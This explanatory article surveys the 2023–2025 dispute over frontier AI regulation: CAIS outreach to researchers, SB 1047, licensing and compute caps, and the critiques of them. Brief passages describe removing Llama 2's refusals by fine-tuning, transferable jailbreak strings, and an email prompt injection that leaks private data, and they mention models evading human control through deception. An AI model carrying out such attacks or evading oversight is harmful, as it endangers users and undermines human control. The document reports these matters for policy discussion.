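# Opposition from machine learning academics and open-source developers to AI safety regulation, 2023 to 2025

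## Why safety advocates sought both researchers' support and new laws

Between 2023 and 2025, lawmakers in the United States considered the first bills aimed at developers of the most powerful AI models. Safety advocates, who campaign for policies to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI, proposed some of these bills and lobbied for others. Many academics in machine learning, the field that produced the models, opposed the bills, as did many programmers who build software on models that anyone can download. The best-known fight was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of very large models, which the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

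The opposition was awkward for safety advocates because some of them had spent the preceding years trying to recruit the same academics. Much of the dispute was about the practical question of who should be allowed to have a copy of a powerful model.

### Training, weights and release

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Given some text, the program uses the weights to calculate a probability for each fragment of text that might come next.

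The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The developer runs the program on real text and compares each prediction with the fragment that followed. The developer then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have improved the prediction, and shifts each weight a little in that direction. After trillions of fragments, which researchers call tokens, the model predicts well enough to answer questions and write code.

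Training a model takes a great deal of arithmetic, which is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that the total for a training run is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Several of the proposed laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin.

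Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, for a tiny fraction of the cost of the original run. Companies use fine-tuning to make a model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, but other people can use it to remove those refusals. Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and two colleagues demonstrated this with Llama 2, spending a few hundred dollars to cut the rate at which it refused harmful instructions to below 1 per cent. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, lists the demonstration among the projects it has supported.

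A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it log what users do, block them, patch the model or withdraw it. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Such a model is called "open weights" or, loosely, "open source", though in the strict sense open-source AI also comes with the code and with information on the training data. At two bytes per weight, the largest Llama 2 model is a file of about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once other people have copied that file, the developer cannot delete or update their copies or the fine-tuned versions they have made. A release is therefore permanent in practice, and any safeguard inside the model lasts only as long as the person holding the file chooses to keep it, unless researchers can find one that survives fine-tuning. The Center for AI Safety has worked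 on this problem. Its *AISN #45* (2024), a review of its year, described a method for making safeguards hard to remove, and granted that open-weight models can help to prevent a concentration of power.

University researchers rely on these releases because they can seldom train anything comparable. CAIS runs a free computing cluster for academics, with 256 A100 processors, a high-end chip of the early 2020s. By a rough calculation, training the largest Llama 2 from scratch would occupy the whole cluster for about ten months, assuming the chips ran at a realistic 40 per cent of their rated speed. Around 200 people had been sharing the cluster by November 2023. Renting access to a closed model is a poor substitute for many purposes, because the researcher cannot examine its internals and the company may change or retire it before anyone repeats the experiment.

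Safety research also needs access to model weights. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of characters that bypassed the safety training of GPT-4, Claude and Bard. Finding such strings requires calculating how each change of character would alter a model's output. That calculation requires the model's weights, which the makers of those three systems kept private. Zou's team used open-weight models for the calculation, then found that the strings also worked on the private systems. A law that discouraged companies from releasing weights could therefore affect a professor whose own models would never come near a compute threshold.

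### How CAIS courted machine learning researchers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) aimed from early on to advance both research and regulation. Its *AISN #28* (2023) argued that reducing risk requires the two together, because neither is enough alone, and that both must come quickly, because nobody knows how fast AI will progress.

CAIS, a small non-profit, could not do the research alone. Most people with the right skills worked in university departments and company laboratories, where catastrophic risk had long been an eccentric interest. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has recalled that a decade or so earlier, people in the field rolled their eyes and walked away at the idea of artificial general intelligence. CAIS wanted most machine learning researchers to know the arguments about AI risk and a significant share of them to work on the problem. It cared particularly about senior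 people. In a cost-effectiveness model built for the organisation, an hour of a professor's work counted as much as ten hours of a research scientist's.

The approach was technical and at first had little to do with law. CAIS helped to organise an "ML safety" workshop at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Mainstream researchers could recognise the topics: making systems hold up against attackers, detecting hidden behaviour, getting models to pursue the goals people intend, and using machine learning for things like cyberdefence. The workshop offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who explained how their work bore on existential risk. The second half gave researchers with no prior interest in extinction a reason to read the arguments and write about them.

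Other prizes worked in a similar way. *CAIS Field Building*, the Center for AI Safety's list of its programmes, includes three best-paper awards at a 2022 computer vision conference and a competition to detect "trojans", hidden triggers that make a neural network suddenly change its behaviour. The trojan competition offered $50,000 in prizes in 2022. The 2023 edition added a track on attacking language models and drew more than 125 teams and 3,400 submissions, by the center's count. *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, a call open until August 2023, promised $50,000 to $100,000 for each winning proposal on how to measure safety, up to $500,000 in all.

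CAIS helped to arrange cheaper evening socials at NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, in 2023, and roughly 300 researchers came to each. That is a respectable turnout for a niche topic, though NeurIPS draws well over ten thousand people. About 100 students, researchers and engineers took part in two rounds of an online course.

Free compute was probably the most valuable thing safety advocates offered researchers. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) opened its compute cluster in February 2023. *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* said that places were "primarily for professors" because capacity was limited, and CAIS names faculty at Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich among the kinds of researcher it has supported. By November 2023, about 200 users had worked on 63 projects and produced 32 papers. Of the laboratories that answered a user survey, 70 per cent said they could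 not have done their project at its current scale without the cluster, and the rest said it had sped them up considerably.

All of these figures come from CAIS. Adding them together would overstate its reach, because the same person may have attended a social, joined a competition team and used the cluster. They count people and papers, and don't measure what anyone thought of the organisation. A professor may accept free computing time for a paper on malware detection (the cluster supported one) without holding any view about extinction. The figures suggest that CAIS had working contact with several hundred machine learning researchers by the end of 2023, some of them senior, and that this contact was worth real money to a fair number of laboratories.

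Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with a programme on risks from advanced AI. Its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) lists a grant of $5.16 million to the center for technical research and field-building. Two more grants, of about $4 million and $1.9 million, followed in 2023, and their descriptions also list advocacy as a purpose. According to Open Philanthropy, a separate grant of $1.43 million paid for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop on adversarial robustness and prizes at NeurIPS 2022.

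### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 CAIS published its best-known document, a single sentence of 22 words. The signatories declared that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and led AI research at Meta, had not signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had. It also listed both authors of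 the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, one author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and Dawn Song, the most cited scholar in computer security. These signatures were well suited to the organisation's aim of making its concern respectable among machine learning researchers.

The CAIS statement drew broad support in large part because it was short. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had published a letter asking for a six-month pause on developing the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed, but few of them worked at the leading laboratories. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that his organisation had wanted to unite experts who might disagree about the particular risks or the remedies. He said a long list of proposed measures would have weakened the message. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*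 (2023) described a preamble that gave another purpose: people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement might make it easier.

The drawback of that breadth was that signing the statement committed nobody to a policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already expressed support for government licences for makers of the largest models, but a researcher who thought licences a terrible idea could still sign. The list is strong evidence that many prominent researchers took the risk seriously in May 2023, but it gives little indication of how they would receive any given bill.

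By the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) account, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded directly to the statement, and the president of the European Commission quoted it in full in her annual address. CAIS was also advising the British government on its AI Safety Summit that year, and had sent a US federal agency a proposed framework for regulating AI. The support of well-known scientists gave CAIS standing with governments, so an organisation with legislative aims had a reason to want researchers on its side besides needing their research.

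### The lobbying arm and SB 1047

In 2024 CAIS launched a sister organisation for political work, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of American non-profit that may make lobbying its main activity, whereas an ordinary charity may do only a limited amount. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at CAIS, said the move was a response to the number of enquiries from policymakers, including Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. They wanted a body that could do more direct policy work.

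Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which generally means they help develop it and campaign for its passage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee named three co-sponsors: the Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. The bill would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models and created a public computing cluster, similar in concept to the one CAIS provided to academics. Wiener's office presented the public cluster as a way for researchers and small companies to take part in large-scale AI development.

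The Center for AI Safety kept seeking researchers' support while it worked on SB 1047, and it reported both efforts in the same newsletter. During 2024 its computing cluster supported 77 new papers, bringing the total since the cluster's launch to 109, from around 350 researchers. The center also held socials at ICML and ICLR for an estimated 200 or more people, ran a NeurIPS workshop that accepted 34 of 51 submissions, and put up $250,000 for a new benchmark competition.

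A professor could therefore have run experiments on the organisation's processors in the spring and learned by the summer that its sister organisation was behind a bill that colleagues called a threat to open weights. This raises the question of whether safety advocates lost goodwill, meaning researchers' readiness to listen to them, work with them or support them in public. Goodwill is separate from agreement that the risk is real, since a researcher might consider extinction a serious possibility and still want nothing more to do with the people lobbying about it.

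### Timeline, March 2023 to December 2025

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter asking for a six-month pause on developing the largest models.
- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman calls for regulation of AI in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.
- 30 May 2023: CAIS publishes the extinction statement.
- September 2023: Wiener unveils SB 294, a framework bill on AI safety, in Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*.
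- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order with reporting duties for models above a compute threshold.
- 8 February 2024: Wiener and the co-sponsors announce SB 1047, one of them in Economic Security California Action's *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024).
- 28 August 2024: The California Assembly passes SB 1047, according to Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024).
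- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes the bill, as Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, recount.
- 9 July 2025: Wiener announces amendments to a new bill, SB 53, which draw on the work of a California expert group, according to Encode AI (2025).
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced models.

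## The case for licences and compute limits

Most rules about technology apply to how people use it. A hospital that buys diagnostic software must follow medical regulations, and a bank that uses software to score borrowers must follow lending law, whoever wrote the program. The AI proposals disputed between 2023 and 2025 mostly placed duties on the company that trains a model, and in some versions those duties applied before training began.

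*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest early case for this approach. Its 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks and a law firm, and also at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which such rules would probably have covered. Authorship did not imply agreement with every claim in the paper.

In "Frontier AI Regulation" (2023), Markus Anderljung and his co-authors wanted to regulate "frontier AI", by which they meant highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. They wrote "could" because they did not think any model available in mid-2023 was that dangerous yet. They left out specialised systems, such as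 a program that searches for toxic molecules. The maker of such a program knows what it is for, so a government can write a law specifically for it.

### Why regulate the model as well as its uses

Anderljung and colleagues based their case on three problems, one of which they called the unexpected capabilities problem. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average prediction error will fall as they add compute and data, but they are much worse at forecasting particular skills. On some tests, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, scores rose suddenly as models grew.

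Other researchers have called these jumps a mirage. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model that is steadily improving will score nothing for a long time and then appear to leap, whereas a test with partial credit would show gradual progress. Anderljung and colleagues replied that people often care about all-or-nothing measures, since a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't, and that nobody knows in advance which partial-credit measure will predict the leap. This seems a fair answer for their purposes, because their argument for regulation depends on dangerous skills being hard to forecast, which can be true even if the skills develop smoothly.

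Capabilities can also appear after release. Users discovered that language models solve more problems when told to work step by step, and companies have since connected models to search engines, calculators and other tools. Years after GPT-3 came out, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Any assessment of what a model can do is therefore provisional if it is made before release.

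The deployment safety problem concerns models whose capabilities the developer already knows about. Users keep finding wordings that get round a model's refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in ordinary material, such as an email that looks harmless to its recipient but contains text that makes an AI assistant send out the recipient's private data. Even a perfectly obedient model wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the harm in a request often depends on information the model doesn't have. For example, the same persuasive paragraph could be used in a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

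What the paper called the proliferation problem bears most directly on open weights. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but running a finished one cost vastly less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. Anderljung and colleagues collected cases of how fast capabilities had spread:

- Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model on application in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.
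- A Stanford team then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later work suggested that such imitations fall short of the original.
- A group of researchers reproduced and released AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, about two years after its announcement.

The authors acknowledged that some of this spread was harmless or beneficial, but they worried that a model with a dangerous capability its developer had missed could spread in the same way.

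Together, these problems explain why the authors thought rules on use would fall short. Such rules work on hospitals, banks and power companies, which regulators can find and penalise. They work badly on criminals and hostile governments, and once those groups have the weights, no company can refuse them service. The developer is the last party that a regulator can reliably reach. The authors also wanted oversight to begin during development, because thieves can take a model before its release.

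The case for licences and compute limits depends heavily on how much danger a given model adds. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm above what people could do without it. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk. Opponents of regulation later emphasised the same comparison.

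### Standards, oversight and licences

The paper proposed building regulation in stages. Governments would first convene AI developers, academics, safety and ethics experts and consumer representatives to write safety standards. Regulators would also need to see what developers were doing, through disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protections. Finally, governments would need a way to make companies comply.

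Under the suggested standards, the restrictions on a model would depend on its assessed risk. The developer would test it for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it did what people intended, and would have outside experts check. A chatbot that could answer school biology questions would face no extra restrictions. An assistant that could help design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, might be released with strong safeguards. If a model could design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and order its manufacture by itself, the developer should keep it from the public and consider deleting it.

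Anderljung and colleagues thought voluntary certification would help with compliance but probably wouldn't be enough. A government could go further and give an authority the power to investigate and fine developers. But fines come after the violation, which may be too late for a pandemic or a stolen model. Under a licensing regime, developers need a government body's permission first, as drug makers, power station operators and banks already do.

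A licence could be required for wide release, much as a drug company has to show test results before it can sell a medicine. A licence could also be required for development, since even an unreleased model might be dangerous if the company used it internally or thieves stole it. To get one, a developer might have to show that it could protect its weights and had assessed the risks before starting a training run. Licensing development has fewer precedents than licensing release, but some exist. Builders of experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before they can fly them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

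The paper presents licensing as one option among several, suitable only for the riskiest activities and only where other approaches look inadequate. It warns that requiring licences for the systems of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk, and that acting too early could lock in bad rules and might slow research on safety and reliability. It also calls for subsidies and other support so that small companies can afford to comply.

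The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" said that licensing could centralise power in the companies that held the licences. It proposed giving government the power to intervene against abuses of market dominance, and supporting wide access to AI systems with low risks and high benefits. It also warned of regulatory capture, because regulators who lack expertise tend to rely on the firms they oversee for it. It suggested independent advisers, waiting periods before officials could take industry jobs, and detailed input from academia and civil society before the proposals were implemented. It also saw "real potential for abuse" by governments, particularly corrupt or authoritarian ones.

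These are the right worries, but each gets only a few sentences, while the safety standards get several pages. A researcher inclined to distrust OpenAI would find the problem stated clearly but most of the solution left for later.

The authors wrote that making models freely available "can be an important public good". It is useful to academics, lowers costs and helps the public hold developers to account. But they thought frontier models might need tighter control. Security researchers often keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has had time to fix it, and the authors suggested that developers might likewise hold back potentially dangerous models until they could show that release was safe.

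The comparison is imperfect because a software company can usually produce a patch in weeks or months, whereas nobody could say when, or whether, an open release of a dangerous model would become safe. They also suggested that developers should be able to withdraw a model quickly if it turned out to be dangerous, which is impossible once the weights are published. None of this would have stopped open releases of ordinary models, but the developer of a model with serious unresolved risks would have had to make a convincing case before releasing the weights.

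### Training compute as the trigger

Developers need to be able to tell whether a law of this kind applies to them. Ideally, dangerous capabilities would determine which models it covers, but nobody can measure those before a model exists. Anderljung and colleagues therefore considered using training compute as a stand-in.

Compute has some attractions for a legislator. Large training runs cost so much that companies plan their compute carefully and know beforehand roughly how many FLOP they will use. The number is simple and fairly objective, and it goes up with general capability. A company that can afford a huge training run can probably also afford lawyers and safety testing.

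The paper's example threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, over a hundred times the compute used to train the largest Llama 2 model. The authors expected a training run of that size to cost around $100 million or more. They suggested exempting all smaller runs, to spare small companies and academics whose models would add very little to the overall risk. Under this version of the proposal, hardly any university researcher would have had to apply for a licence.

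They also saw two weaknesses in a fixed compute threshold. First, training methods improve, so the same compute produces a more capable model each year and the threshold lets through increasingly powerful systems. A formula could lower the threshold over time to compensate. Second, somebody could download an open-weight model from just under the threshold and continue training it until the total went over. To address this, they briefly suggested in an appendix "minimal requirements" on the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold, which in their example would mean models above 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP. The suggestion shows how a rule aimed at a handful of giant training runs can end up covering smaller open models. Some groups later proposed much lower thresholds.

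The approach assumes that dangerous models will stay expensive to build. The authors conceded that if millions of people could build one, governments might do better to regulate how models are used and strengthen society's defences.

Three months later President Biden's executive order put a compute threshold into American policy. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the general threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, and the threshold for models trained on biological data was 10²³. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) covered "dual-use" models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

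The order required companies above the threshold to give the government information, but they didn't need a licence to train or release their models. It lasted fifteen months, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, marks it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Federal policy has since moved explicitly away from licensing. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed in June 2026, includes arrangements for giving the government early access to frontier models, but the section on those arrangements does not authorise mandatory licensing or permits for new models.

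### Licences in *Science* and in the Senate

Some of the best-known researchers in the field supported licences for future systems. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues set out a plan in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which they circulated in October 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024. Many of the 25 authors were machine learning professors, at Berkeley, Toronto, Oxford and elsewhere, so the proposal came from within the field.

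Their main argument was that developers should carry the burden of proof on safety. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't reliably show that it lacks one, because the model may behave differently in a slightly different setting or after further improvement. They also doubted that governments could quickly build enough expertise to do all the testing. Developers would instead have to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system will keep risk within acceptable limits, supported by evidence and by claims that an outsider could disprove. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already produce safety cases. Government experts and independent auditors would check the argument, and developers would be liable if their claims later turned out to be wrong.

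Bengio and colleagues argued that governments should be ready to license the development of "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as autonomous systems that might get round human control. Governments should also be ready to halt development if worrying capabilities appeared, until adequate protections existed. Bengio and colleagues wanted requirements to tighten automatically as AI reached particular capabilities and to relax if progress slowed. Their governance plan included no FLOP figure. They wanted the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems, and asked regulators to protect low-risk academic research from undue bureaucracy.

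This is a fairly strong answer to anyone who feared for ordinary university work, but a less reassuring one for supporters of open weights in the long run. The same passage says that governments should be prepared to require access controls, and security good enough to keep out state-backed hackers. A company can't meet those conditions while offering the weights for download. The plan could therefore rule out open release of the most capable future systems, even though it doesn't ban open models.

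Licensing had come up in the US Senate before either paper appeared. In their own licensing proposal, Anderljung and colleagues cited statements from the hearing of 16 May 2023, where Altman, a supporter of licences, had testified before the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They also quoted Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Matheny favoured a licensing regime and linked it directly to open models. He wanted the government to be able to say that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world", and described the misuse of open-sourced models as something to prevent.

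Matheny was blunter than those who quoted him, and a developer who heard only his version could reasonably have concluded that licensing meant restrictions on open weights. The general idea had some public support. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52 per cent of Americans supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, and a later survey that found 70 per cent support. These polls are weak evidence of whether people would accept the drawbacks of such a system.

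### Compute caps

All the figures so far are compute thresholds, which developers may cross. Under the 2023 executive order, a company could train a model with ten times the threshold amount as long as it reported what the order required. A compute cap is an amount that developers may not exceed. Critics sometimes confused the two, understandably, because both appear in proposals as a large number of FLOP.

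*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023) offered draft wording for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Two years later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit founded in 2000, published the most detailed proposal for a cap. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI spent most of its history on technical AI safety research and turned towards policy and public communication from mid-2023.

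Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) for MIRI. It shows what some safety advocates want when they don't need to get a bill through a legislature. It can't have caused the opposition to SB 1047, because it appeared more than a year after Newsom vetoed that bill.

The authors start from the claim that nobody knows how to make an AI far more capable than humans share human goals. They object to licensing for the same reason, arguing that a regulator who doesn't know how to make such a system safe can't usefully certify one. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. They argue that even a 10 per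 cent chance justifies stopping until the problem is solved, which could take decades.

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and its main limits would be as follows.

| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft | Example of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | About a week on 16 H100 chips |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Largest Llama 2, about 8 × 10²³ |
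| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10²⁴ |

The cap is a hundred times lower than the 10²⁶ figure from 2023, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded it. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it low to leave a wide margin for error. They would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can predict those before training, so they limit compute instead, as Anderljung and colleagues did. A training run in the middle band would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only techniques on an approved list. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

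The draft lets people keep using existing open-weight models, but bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train any existing model further. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less than that.

To enforce the cap, countries would have to put every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is well above what hobbyists own, but it would affect universities. The CAIS cluster is about five times as powerful as 16 H100s, so it would have to be monitored.

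The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, an amount an unmonitored cluster could supply in a week. A cap on compute alone would therefore stop working fairly soon, and governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, eventually including home computers.

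The agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training methods that avoid large data centres. Some of this research could continue under supervision, but countries would have to prohibit anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the rest. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. However, much of the work machine learning academics do is meant to make models better or more efficient, and an international body would decide where the boundary lay.

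Verification would cover individual scientists. Governments might interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, track their employment, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the field is small. They estimate that there are about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies and about 70,000 people at the leading conferences.

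They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments could abuse inspection powers. But they argue that the alternative is worse, because on the present course they expect between one and ten people to end up controlling the first superintelligence, if anyone can control it at all. They also accept that no government is yet willing to sign such an agreement, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures between countries.

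## The case against regulating models

Supporters of licences focused on developers because they are the last party a regulator can reliably reach. Critics answered that the danger in a general-purpose model comes from what people later do with it, and that controls on developers would leave a very powerful tool with a few companies. Much of this criticism appeared in the summer of 2023, around the time of the Frontier AI Regulation paper. It came mostly from researchers and open-source developers, many of whom wanted a different kind of regulation.

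### Regulating uses

Jeremy Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches deep learning free online. On 10 July 2023 he published a long essay against licensing. The essay began as a review of the Frontier AI Regulation paper, whose authors had sent him drafts. One author, Yo Shavit, helped him sharpen his criticism of the paper.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) starts from the point that a model is a mathematical function, which turns numbers into other numbers and can do nothing until somebody connects it to something. The maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, can't guarantee that nobody will use it to write a blackmail note. The law usually punishes the blackmailer and leaves the toolmaker alone unless it was negligent.

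Howard therefore wanted governments to regulate high-risk applications such as medicine. Anyone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose the connection, and some connections would need safety checks first. He also wanted to secure the infrastructure itself. Securing every benchtop DNA printer that could make a dangerous pathogen would be a big job, he argued, but a much smaller one than policing the world's computers.

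Regulating uses rather than models works well for harms that a regulator can see and correct, like a bank's biased lending software. It works less well for the cases that worried safety advocates. Liability is unlikely to deter a terrorist, and somebody would have to secure DNA printers before a capable model became available, because nobody can recall its weights afterwards. Whether a general-purpose product needs its own rules depends on how dangerous it is, so the comparison with pens works only if models are not dangerous enough to need them. Governments make car manufacturers meet safety standards even though most road deaths result from how people drive.

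Howard also argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because harm requires use. The distinction between development and use was clearer in 2023 than it is now, because developers increasingly train and test models by letting them run code and operate other software. A model can therefore be in use, in Howard's sense, well before its release.

Some academics preferred a middle course. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that a single AI super-regulator would duplicate or conflict with agencies that already had authority over parts of the field. It favoured outside audits under government oversight and compulsory reporting of harmful incidents. These would let officials learn about risks without making the government much larger. However, incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, so they suit frequent small harms better than rare enormous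 ones.

### Howard on the concentration of power

Howard's essay mainly considers what would happen if licensing worked as intended. If AI stops well short of superhuman ability, he argues, licences would be an unnecessary burden that would let established companies capture part of a valuable market, an outcome he could tolerate. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, which is the case the proposals were meant for, he thinks they could be disastrous.

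He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, so a regulator who demands safety must deny the public access to the model itself. People would instead get a restricted service, like the chat window through which OpenAI offers GPT-4. Those inside the company would still have the full model and could fine-tune it, study it and use it for anything.

If the technology is as powerful as supposed, anyone who wants to compete will need access to the full model. A rich company or government can train its own leading model, which Howard thought cost roughly $100 million. Others can steal the weights, using bribery or blackmail if necessary, or work their way into a position at the company or the regulator. Containing the technology would then require extreme measures. Governments would eventually have to monitor personal computers, because volunteers could pool their gaming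 machines to train a model over the internet.

Meanwhile, the leaders would pull further ahead because better models help to build better models. A licensing board would decide who could join them, making it possibly the most powerful body in the world and an obvious target for regulatory capture. Howard expected this to lead to violence or subjugation, as he thought large differences in power usually had. He called this a "Dislightenment", a reversal of the Enlightenment idea that ordinary people could be trusted with education and the vote.

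The point about insiders is strong because even a perfectly run licensing system leaves some people with an unrestricted model. "Frontier AI Regulation" mentioned this problem but largely left it for later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty is much stricter than any licence, has the same fear.

Howard proposed giving everyone the model. Most people are not criminals, so he expected defenders with full access to outnumber attackers and to find threats faster than one company's staff could. This is the weakest part of his argument, because outnumbering attackers helps less in some fields than in others. When thousands of programmers look for a software flaw, the first to find it can issue a fix. But a single attacker with an engineered virus needs to succeed only once, and a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute even if millions of well-meaning people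 have the same AI. Howard does not work through such a case, although it matters most in his second future.

Publishing weights also does less to equalise power than it might seem. A company with a hundred thousand processors can run far more copies of a model than a university with a few dozen. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) are sympathetic to open release and think it can increase competition among businesses that build on models, but they doubt it will do much to reduce concentration in computing and specialised chips.

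Howard appears to claim both that licences can't stop models from spreading and that they would concentrate the technology in a few companies. Both can be true if licences restrain honest people but not thieves. But the more a model leaks, the weaker the companies' monopoly becomes, so he can't argue against the same law by assuming the worst version of both outcomes.

He added that there was plenty of time to decide, citing an analysis that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 at below 1 per cent. Few forecasters would give such a low estimate in 2026. It is also an odd figure to cite in an essay mainly about what to do if AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

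### Whether governments could enforce licences

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had made a more practical case in June 2023 in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written for the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They argued that malicious developers would not apply for a licence, so a government would have to find them. One suggestion was to make data centres report customers who used large amounts of compute. That would work only while dangerous models needed that much compute, and the amount they need keeps falling.

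Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the best open models when they were writing, was trained on 384 processors for 60 days, which they estimated cost less than $1 million. They wrote that a threshold covering only the largest training runs might be more feasible, but would "at most, buy a few years of time". After that, too many people could afford to train a dangerous model for anyone to police them.

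Falcon is a poor example of the models that licences were meant to cover. Its training compute was about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, estimated from the number and type of its processors and assuming they ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed. That is about 1/400 of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the Frontier AI Regulation paper. Falcon's low cost shows that capable models were getting cheap, which nobody disputed, but it is weak evidence about whether a government could monitor the few companies with $100 million to spend.

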